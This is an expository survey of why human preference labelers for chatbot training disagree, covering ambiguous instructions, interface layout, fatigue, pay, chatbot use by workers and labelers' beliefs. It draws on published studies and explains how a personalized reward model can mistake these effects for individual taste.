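Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell their landlord that the rent will be late because they lost their job. Response A is warm but offers little advice. Response B explains tenants' rights and drafts a letter, but is curt. Say B scores 2 higher than A on information and 2 lower on support, in Bradley–Terry units.

Two labelers, Ruth and Omar, have the same tastes. If they were in this situation themselves, both would give information three quarters of the weight and support one quarter, so B would lead by $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 2 = 1$ and each would choose it 73% of the time. But the instructions ask for the more helpful response. Ruth takes "helpful" to mean informative and ignores support, so B leads by 2 for her, while Omar takes it to mean supportive and ignores information, so B trails by 2 for him.

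| | Ruth ("helpful" means informative) | Omar ("helpful" means supportive) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses B on the job | 88% | 12% |
| Gives the same answer when the pair is repeated | 79% | 79% |
| Would choose B for themselves | 73% | 73% |

Ruth and Omar agree with themselves 79% of the time and with each other only 21% of the time. By the test in the previous section, this is excellent evidence of stable individual differences. If all their pairs resembled this one, a personalized reward model would predict 88% of their held-out labels and a pooled model would predict 50%, so a researcher could report a gain of 38 percentage points.

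The gain would disappear when Ruth and Omar used the chatbot themselves. The personalized model would be right 73% of the time for Ruth and 27% for Omar, an average of 50%, no better than the pooled model. A single model of the taste they share would be right 73% of the time for both.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that personalization may be appropriate if labelers disagree because of their values, but that researchers should fix the question if labelers understand it differently. Repeating the question won't show which is the case, as Ruth and Omar's records illustrate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labelers about how they interpret the criteria, or borrowing methods from test design such as differential item functioning analysis. For an exam, this analysis checks whether people in one group do worse on a particular question than people of equal overall ability in another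 group.

A lab could similarly ask labelers separately which response is more informative, which is more supportive and which is more helpful. Ruth and Omar would give similar answers to the first two questions but different answers to the third. That would show that they disagree about which response is "helpful", but not whether they understand the word differently or have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues did not run such a test on preference data, so their paper doesn't show how common the problem is.

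### Cases the rules leave out

Even ordinary words leave some cases unclear. For *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) asked crowdworkers to find images that made the question "Is there a dog in this image?" hard to answer. One worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua with the description "toy dog". The researchers had thought the term meant children's toys, and learned from this example that it also covers small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognized him as Dog the Bounty Hunter, a television personality.

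Pradhan and colleagues then had workers label images under different versions of the instructions, with nine workers for each version of each task. Adding random examples to the instructions almost always made the labels more accurate, and adding examples of ambiguous cases, with the answers the researchers wanted, helped more. Without these examples, in two tasks where the researchers had a less obvious meaning in mind, such as counting wolves and foxes as dogs, the majority vote was right on fewer than half of the ambiguous images. A lone dissenter may therefore be the worker who understood the task as intended, although a model that learns from agreement would treat that worker as an outlier.

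*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sorts response pairs by what a list of written principles implies about them. A pair is a consensus if at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other, a conflict if two principles favor different responses, and a case of indifference if no principle favors either. Labelers have to use their own discretion in conflicts and cases of indifference, which *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes make up a large part of the data that Buyl and colleagues examined. Labelers disagreed even in cases of consensus, which suggests that some misread or ignored the principles.

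Longer rules can't remove this discretion entirely. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the problem to law, where even a precise rule needs interpretation in a new case. Courts limit the variation by ranking some laws above others, following earlier rulings and using established methods of interpretation. InstructGPT's labelers had rough equivalents in their ranked priorities and the researchers' answers in the chat room. But a labeler who missed one of those answers might have kept judging such cases differently from everyone else, and the difference would appear in the data as a stable trait tied to their worker ID.

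### Rules that change

A change of rules can look like a difference between people, as in the earlier example of weekly batches. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this in named entity recognition, where labelers mark the names in a text and classify them as people, places, organizations or other things. Several teams have revised a widely used English dataset for this task that dates from 2003. In the latest revision, national sports teams, public facilities and Atlanta in "the flight to Atlanta" all count as organizations.

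Peng and colleagues sampled 200 disagreements between the original English labels and this revision. They also examined every disagreement between two versions of a Danish test set, and between two people who had independently labeled texts in Bavarian. A linguist who spoke the language assigned each disagreement a cause:

| Cause | English (200) | Danish (118) | Bavarian (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
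| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Labeler's error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |

The 80% figure comes from comparing two versions that teams had made under different rules, so one would expect guidelines to be the main cause of disagreement. In the Bavarian comparison, guidelines explained only about a sixth of the disagreements. That comparison is closer to a preference dataset, in which several people do the same job at about the same time.

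Deciding what caused a disagreement also takes judgment. A second linguist checked 50 of the English cases, and the two linguists reached a kappa of 0.62, well short of full agreement. They had most trouble deciding whether a labeler lacked knowledge or the text lacked context. The classification also depends on which guidelines are used. Labelers disagreed over whether the supermarket chain Edeka, mentioned as a destination in a Bavarian text, was a place or an organization. Peng and colleagues counted this as an error under the Bavarian rules, but say they would have attributed it to a change of guidelines in the English data.

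Labelers can also change how they interpret the same written rules. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people applied guidelines differently as they gained experience. A worker who contributed 200 labels and one who contributed 20,000 may differ partly for this reason.

### Examples that labelers copy

Instructions usually include examples, which can influence labelers more than the rules do. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language datasets whose questions crowdworkers had written. In the average dataset, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions followed the same short word pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions that workers wrote. In the instructions for a dataset about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although they could have written "for how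 much time" or "what is the duration of".

When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the dominant pattern became much less common. Workers had therefore copied at least part of the pattern from the examples, though the rest may simply be the natural way to ask such questions.

These workers were writing questions, and the study doesn't show that people who choose between responses copy examples to the same extent. They probably copy them to some extent. If the thorough answer wins in all five worked examples, a new labeler may well conclude that the client likes thorough answers.

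If all workers see the same examples, copying shifts everyone's labels in the same direction, so it doesn't create differences between workers. But Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample of examples to make the dataset more varied. This is sensible for a dataset of questions. In a preference dataset, it could give each worker's labels a different bias, which a personalization method would learn as that worker's taste. A lab that follows the advice should at least record which examples each worker saw.

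### The same definitions on different screens

The layout of the task can change the labels even when the written definitions stay the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five interfaces. Everyone read the same kind of tutorial, with definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and labeled up to 50 tweets. In each interface, three people labeled each of the 3,000 tweets.

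| Interface | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

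Depending on the interface, labelers marked 26.8% to 33.5% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% to 59.0% as offensive. They used both labels least when the two questions were on the same screen. In three of the four comparisons where only the order differed, a question got more positive answers when it came first. Labelers were randomly assigned to interfaces, so differences in their views are unlikely to explain these results.

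Kern and colleagues also trained language models on the labels from each interface. The models' predictions differed, but each model predicted labels from its own interface no better than labels from the others. The interface therefore changed the training data, but the models did not learn a pattern specific to their interface that they could apply to new labels.

An effect of this size is hard to see in one worker's labels. If a worker labels 50 tweets and considers about 30% of such tweets hateful, the share they mark will vary by about 6.5 percentage points from one set of tweets to another, roughly the largest difference between interfaces. A 7-point difference would be clear with thousands of labels per worker, as in TL;DR. It would still separate workers only if they had used different interfaces, and most projects probably give everyone the same one. Some people may be more sensitive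 to the layout than others, but this experiment could not detect that because each person saw only one version.

### Telling the causes apart

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They separate five sources of problems with labels, which call for different remedies. The examples here apply their definitions to preference pairs:

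| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The instructions say to check the facts, and the labeler didn't | Retrain or remove the labeler |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether completeness matters more than brevity | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The prompt refers to an attachment that the labeler can't see | Repair or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The labeler likes short answers | Improve the instructions |
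| Identity | The lab wanted doctors' judgments, and the labeler isn't a doctor | Recruit different labelers |

Harvey and colleagues prescribe the same remedy for ambiguity and subjectivity, which makes sense if a lab wants one consistent standard. A personalization researcher wants to remove the ambiguity and keep the subjectivity, and more detailed instructions could easily remove both. Under Harvey and colleagues' definition of identity, even the most careful contractor may be the wrong person to ask if a lab wants to know what end users prefer.

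They recommend letting labelers mark an item as impossible to judge, which would separate gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions. They also suggest repeating questions to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. This could work if an unclear rule makes people answer inconsistently, but Ruth and Omar each settled on one meaning and kept to it, so repeating questions would make the ambiguity look like a difference in taste.

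High agreement doesn't prove that the instructions were clear, since labelers can all misunderstand them in the same way. The pattern of disagreement doesn't prove it either. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers refined their guidelines on about 50 pilot items before five people labeled each item in the main dataset. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. The pilot was a good precaution, but the 1% is weak evidence, because labelers who split over two plausible readings of a rule will never give five different answers.

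Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, propose a useful test for whether disagreement over labels of toxic comments reflects real differences of opinion. Disagreement should shrink as labelers get more information and time if it arises because they misunderstand the instructions, the instructions don't define the right choice, or the comments are shown without their context. Differences of opinion should remain.

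The effect of giving labelers more information depends on the kind of information. Showing them the comment being replied to can clear up a misunderstanding without changing their opinions. A detailed rule may instead specify which opinion to apply, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so the large drop in disagreement there doesn't mean that the labelers had misunderstood "hateful". In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) reviewed work on whether one sentence follows from another and found no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by incomplete guidelines or by labelers' behavior.

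### When a reading expresses values

A defender of worker IDs can reply that labelers' values influence how they interpret the instructions. Omar may take "helpful" to mean supportive because he believes that people in trouble need comfort first. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that helpfulness involves trade-offs which labelers weigh according to their values. Similarly, Buyl and colleagues say that when principles conflict, a labeler's choice shows which one they think should take priority. If so, rewriting the instructions to remove such differences would discard some of what personalization is meant to capture.

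The best support for this reply is Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition of hate speech produced much the same disagreements as a question about personal feelings. But different people answered the two questions, so the experiment can't show that any individual's reading of the definition matched their own feelings. Hate speech is also a moral subject on which many people have firm views, whereas a labeler is less likely to have a moral reason for taking "overly long" to mean more than 200 words.

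A value that shapes how a labeler reads the instructions may also concern how a chatbot should treat other people. Omar might believe that a chatbot should comfort strangers, but still want a draft letter when his own rent is late. His labels would then reflect a real belief about how chatbots should behave, but they would be a poor guide to the answers he wants for himself. That belief would still matter to a lab that gave him authority over the model's general behavior.

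A lab could check by asking the same labelers, on separate days, which response in each pair is more helpful according to the instructions and which they would rather receive if the question were theirs. Separating the questions would make one answer less likely to influence the other. If Omar chose the supportive response both times, his reading of the instructions would partly reflect his own taste. If he chose the draft letter for himself, a model meant to serve him should learn from the second answer.

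## Fatigue, pay and working conditions

Ruth and Omar disagreed because they understood "helpful" differently, but each read both responses before choosing. A labeler paid per comparison has a reason to read less. Effort depends on the hour, the pay and the risk that the client rejects the work, and it can change which response a labeler picks.

Most measurements of these effects come from people who labeled images or short texts. Comparing two chatbot answers usually takes more reading, so labelers save more time by taking shortcuts. Shortcuts are also harder to catch, because often neither choice is wrong.

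### Settling for an acceptable answer

In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick used the term "satisficing" to describe how some survey respondents settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. They may think about the question only briefly, or not at all. Typical signs are choosing the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with any statement presented, and giving every item on a list nearly the same rating. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when questions are hard and when people lack ability or motivation.

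A preference labeler can satisfice by choosing the left response whenever it looks fine, or by choosing the longer one. Labelers can also learn which answers create extra work. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave incorrect answers to make a survey less burdensome. If "much better" opened a box asking for an explanation and "slightly better" did not, some labelers would probably stop choosing "much better".

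*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) looked for fatigue and satisficing in about nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and some checked the answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed over weeks or months, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking.

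Checking accuracy does not catch every shortcut, however. A few workers gradually began writing sentences true of almost any picture. Hata and colleagues classified about 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions and 2% of those who wrote questions as satisficers, based on how little their wording varied. Their work was correct, so other workers approved it. A preference labeler who always picks the longer response could go unnoticed in the same way if the longer response is usually better.

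Most workers found a strategy early and kept it. A worker's accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to have average accuracy. This consistency helps a lab that wants reliable workers, but it also means that a shortcut a worker adopts in the first hour can affect thousands of that worker's labels. The busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the tasks, and the personalization studies on TL;DR mostly relied on these busy workers.

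### Changes within a session and between days

MTurk workers can stop when they are tired, and an average over months can hide a bad final hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines single sessions, using data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each classified 200 images. The images included 10 attention checks, which have obvious answers and catch people who aren't looking. Average accuracy was 94.9%. One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then fell sharply. This worker passed 6 of the 10 checks, about what one would expect from someone who paid attention for only the first 60% of the session.

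Two other workers passed the checks even though their accuracy changed gradually during the session, so passing does not guarantee steady accuracy. Because the researchers picked these three workers for their drifting accuracy, the cases cannot be used to estimate how common drift is.

Agreement can also decline over a longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over about ten weeks, their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Any two of them gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

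Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label without paying attention, because two of them gave the same label in increasingly long runs. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But given how common each label was overall, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6, so the late runs were only slightly longer than expected by chance. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly before agreement fell.

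The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The researchers attribute this to tests and deadlines, which made the students spread out their work. But students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and discussing it, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

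Hidden repeats show one person's drift more directly. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers. One possible label was "annoying", which is closer to a judgment of taste than most labeling tasks require. The second labeler found 5.6% of the contrasts in recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a different standard on the second day explains the change better than growing tiredness does.

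The first labeler's rate hardly changed after the first fifth of the work, but they changed 19 of 80 labels when shown the same items again. About as many labels changed to "annoying" as away from it. Drift doesn't explain these changes, which look more like close decisions. They fit Ghafouri and colleagues' point that even people who pass attention checks can be inconsistent.

Earlier items can also influence how labelers rate later ones. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which may explain some of their disagreement. Beck and colleagues (2024) reported order effects in labels of hate speech and offensive language. If a labeler becomes stricter overall,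 their choice between two answers is largely unaffected, because they judge both more strictly. But a change in what they notice can affect the choice. After ten rambling answers, for example, a labeler may care more about brevity in the next comparison.

### Payment and rejected work

Payment per item rewards speed. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), researchers tried to limit the pressure to rush by paying $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take at most 15 minutes, which works out to at least $25 an hour. But a labeler who finished in half that time would earn $50 an hour. Hourly pay removes this incentive, although a manager who counts completed items can bring it back.

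In a survey of MTurk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% said bonuses make them try harder, and 49.3% said the same of higher ordinary pay. But one worker said extremely high rates cause rushing, because people try to complete as many tasks as possible before others take the rest.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), 1,000 MTurk workers proofread a text. Those who could earn a bonus for good work found 1.3 more typos on average than those who could not. An unconditional bonus, which amounts to higher pay, also improved the work. The researchers suggest that workers treat all pay as conditional on quality, since MTurk clients can reject work and refuse to pay for it. Neither the survey nor the experiment compares payment per item with payment per hour, so they can't show how much paying per item changes labels.

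A worker whose work is rejected loses the fee and also gets a lower approval rating, which limits access to other jobs. For example, Hata and colleagues' tasks were open only to workers with a rating of 95%. Hata and colleagues tested whether workers do just enough to avoid rejection by randomly assigning 1,134 people to different acceptance thresholds on a task that involved checking image descriptions. Some had to get 96% of recent attention checks right, and others only 70%. Half of each group could see their score and the threshold.

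Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and the threshold had no significant effect on it. The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below it. Almost everyone with the visible 70% threshold continued in the same situation.

This kind of departure matters for preference data because "accuracy" often means agreement with the client or with other labelers. A labeler with unusual tastes would have more work rejected and might leave, so the labelers with the longest records would be people whose choices the client already liked. InstructGPT's screening removed dissenters before the job began, and a strict acceptance rule could remove more of them during it.

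### Clear rules and a bonus for accuracy

A bonus can only help if labelers know what the client counts as correct. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied both the instructions and the pay. They recruited 307 people through Prolific to decide whether each of 100 photographs showed a building entrance without barriers for wheelchair users.

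One group had full rules, which banned steps, limited doorsteps to a height of 2 centimeters, and required a handrail on ramps. A second group had incomplete rules, which left out the height limit and the handrail. A third had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Within each group, randomly selected people could earn £3 on top of the basic £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right.

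| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Without the bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| With the bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Full rules with the bonus | 86.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 87.5% for the last group. Full rules improved accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the general standard, and the bonus improved it by about 2. People who could earn the bonus took 27% longer over each image, but the bonus produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy only for those with full rules. More effort apparently did little for people who had to guess the researchers' exact criteria.

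The correct answers were based on the full rules, so anyone given only the general standard lost marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, even though they had never seen the rule requiring one. Part of the 11-point gap therefore reflects whether people knew the researchers' criteria rather than how careful they were.

To pay a similar bonus for preference labels, a lab would need to define a correct answer, such as the researchers' choice or the majority's. Labelers would then have a financial reason to predict that choice and ignore their own tastes. The bonus might make them read more carefully but also make their labels worse evidence of what they like.

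### Labelers who ask a chatbot

Some workers save effort by giving the task to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier task in which MTurk workers summarized texts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier that recognizes machine-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced model use by about half.

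Both estimates date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of the current rate. They also concern writing tasks, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it does in choosing between two responses. Chatbot use is harder to detect in a click, though, because there is no text for a classifier to examine. Labelers are probably most tempted to use a chatbot when they must read long answers or write a justification for each choice.

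Suppose one labeler always asks the same chatbot which response is better. The labeler's choices could be very consistent, and a personalized reward model might predict them well, but the preferences it learned for that worker ID would be the chatbot's. If a second labeler used a different chatbot, the dataset would seem to contain two people with distinct and stable tastes. If all the labelers used the same chatbot, they would seem to agree more than they really do.

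### How distress could change preference labels

The effects described so far concern effort, but working conditions might also change what labelers find appealing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labelers under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. The strain might come from other work, such as classifying violent material for safety systems, or from comparing responses to prompts about abuse and self-harm.

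In their model, a share $f$ of labels comes from labelers in the altered state, which changes the probability of choosing a certain response by $\delta$. If $p_0$ is the usual probability, the proportion in the dataset becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If labelers normally choose the more validating response 50% of the time, and the strain adds 15 percentage points on 20% of labels, they choose it 53% of the time overall. A reward model that fits this rate exactly scores the validating response 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it back to 50%.

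Reinforcement learning can enlarge such a small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the validating response against the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.3.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how an auditor could test their account with timestamped labels. Drift in preferences during a session or over several weeks would support it if the drift follows a rise in the share of distressing prompts and remains after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. The account would be weakened if preferences stay stable under those controls, the same person shows no drift within sessions, or a change of instructions explains the drift.

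They would also expect several labelers' choices to shift at the same time around events such as a policy change. Such a shift is ambiguous, because a new rule about tone would change everyone's choices on the same day without affecting anyone's mood.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this audit but do not carry it out on labelers' data, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts, and would not examine labelers. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so the pilot could test their measures of style but not whether tired or distressed people caused that style. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from people who compare chat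 responses.

### Which effects stay with the worker ID

A labeler's state varies from one label to the next, but it also has an average. The state term $s_{it}$ from the earlier sum can be divided accordingly:

$$s_{it} = \bar{s}_i + u_{it}$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is labeler $i$'s usual state on the job and $u_{it}$ is the departure from it at time $t$. The departures largely cancel over thousands of labels, so a labeler's personal vector captures their tastes plus any difference between their usual state and that of other labelers.

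Suppose two labelers have the same tastes. Each picks the longer response half the time when rested, but 73% of the time when tired, because it looks more complete at a glance. The first labeler works varied hours and is tired for 20% of their labels, so they pick the longer response 55% of the time. The second always works in the evening after another job and is tired for 80% of their labels, so they pick it 68% of the time. With 1,000 labels each, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. A personalization method trained on these labels would predict that the second labeler likes longer answers more than the first does, even though the two have the same preferences when rested.

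If both labelers were tired for 20% of their labels, they would no longer differ from each other, but tiredness would still affect their labels. Both would pick the longer response 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on their pooled labels would be fitted as if the extra 5 points reflected quality. The same is true of strain that affects a whole team.

| Influence | Mostly averages out if | Can pass for a personal preference if |
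|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Hours vary | One labeler always works the evening shift |
| Preceding items | Everyone's queue is in random order | One labeler always gets distressing prompts |
| Experience | Labelers have similar amounts of practice | One labeler has been on the job far longer |
| Shortcuts | Labelers use them only on occasional bad days | One labeler uses the same shortcut every day |
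| Use of a chatbot | It is rare | One labeler asks the same chatbot every time |

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) estimate how much lasting and passing influences affected four people's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. A typical label had about an 18% chance of differing from the consensus. The chance was 23% for a labeler one standard deviation more prone to differing than average, 22% for an equally unusual trial, and 32% for an unusually difficult item. The lasting differences between these labelers were thus only slightly larger than the passing ones, although four labelers are too few for a precise comparison.

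Two months later, the same people judged their own labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were. A typical labeler rejected about 7% of their own, but the rate would be 2% for someone one standard deviation below average and 21% for someone one above. Inconsistency can therefore be a lasting trait, so a worker ID may reliably identify someone who is hard to predict without showing what that person likes.

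Researchers still lack good estimates of how much fatigue alters particular kinds of labels. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that assigns work according to labelers' mood and tiredness, and the system reduced errors. But the labelers were simulated, and Mortágua had to assume how much fatigue worsened their performance, using 2% in some runs and 4% in others.

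A lab could measure the effect of fatigue on its own labelers by rotating their shifts at random and repeating some pairs at different hours. Timestamps would show whether a labeler favors longer answers only late in the day. The lab couldn't detect a shortcut used at all hours this way, but it might do so from the time spent on each comparison, since nobody can read two 400-word answers in ten seconds. A slow choice is harder to interpret, because the labeler may have been reading carefully, waiting for a chatbot's verdict or taking a break.

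## Evidence that labelers' differences reflect beliefs and tastes

A labeler who always works tired can give the same labels as one who prefers long answers. To show that a difference between labelers comes from their values, researchers therefore need evidence of those values besides the labels. Some researchers who study offensive language have gathered it by asking labelers what they believe.

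### Beliefs that predict labels

The best-known of these studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), predates ChatGPT. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans of varied races and politics through MTurk. Each rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords not aimed at anyone. The participants then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, which were measured with a scale that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

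The table gives the correlation between a person's score on each measure and their average rating of the five posts of each kind. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Measure | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
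| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation ($0.57^2$) in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. Rating habits can't easily explain this. Someone who rates everything harshly would rate all three kinds of post as more racist, but people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist and the posts in African American English as slightly more racist. Tiredness and chance wouldn't produce that pattern either.

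The correlations probably overstate how well beliefs predict a single label. Participants answered the attitude questions right after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings. The correlations also use each person's average rating of five posts, which is easier to predict than one rating. If a person's ratings of any two anti-Black posts correlate at 0.3, for example, the correlation of −0.57 would shrink to about −0.38 for a single post, and racist beliefs would account for 14% of the variation rather than 33%.

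Sap and colleagues ran a second study that resembled an ordinary labeling job, with 571 posts, 173 people and six ratings per post. The links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same directions as in the first study, but several were only borderline significant. One reason may be that they measured each attitude with a single question this time.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately asked participants for their own perceptions and did not define offensiveness. Beliefs would presumably matter less under detailed guidelines, which removed most of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

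PluriHarms is the closest recent parallel. Li, Mire and colleagues measured participants' psychological traits and demographics, and found that both predicted how harmful people considered a request to an AI assistant. One group of traits, for example, contrasted a concern with power and authority with benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare. Traits and demographics also interacted, so the effect of one depended on others. But the study had only 100 participants, which is a small sample for finding such interactions.

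### Safety ratings without a measure of belief

The DICES dataset, which researchers often cite alongside this work, is closer in subject to the training of chat models. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 had each rated every conversation, so the raters' differences can't be explained by their having seen different conversations. Most datasets have only three to five ratings per conversation.

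The raters often disagreed, and some groups had more internal agreement than others. White raters, for example, agreed with one another more often than multiracial raters did. But the dataset records race, gender and age, not beliefs. Aroyo and colleagues use these categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure, and they say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and unsuitable items.

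The scoring rule makes that separation harder because it can make a small difference in habit look like a large disagreement about safety. Raters answered 16 detailed safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". Suppose two raters hold the same views, but one answers "yes" by mistake or out of caution 1% of the time and the other 3% of the time. If each answer is independent, the first will call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe and the second 39%.

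In-house experts also rated the conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts may have had stricter values, but they also wrote the guidelines for this kind of work and knew the policy better.

### What labelers disagree about in chat responses

The main evidence on preference pairs comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four labelers judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Their paper, *Diverging Preferences*, defines a pair as diverging if labelers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39%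 of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

Those shares alone are weak evidence of differing tastes. If four labelers had identical preferences but made errors at the rate that could explain the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors, at least one would dissent on half of all pairs. Random error is a less plausible explanation for the 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where two labelers strongly preferred opposite responses.

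Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs to find out what people were disagreeing about, and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
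| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The responses contain errors in only 14% to 24% of these disagreements. In most of the rest, a sensible person could want either response. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. If labelers disagreed mainly because some missed mistakes, far more pairs should have contained mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from labelers' individual tastes, not their errors.

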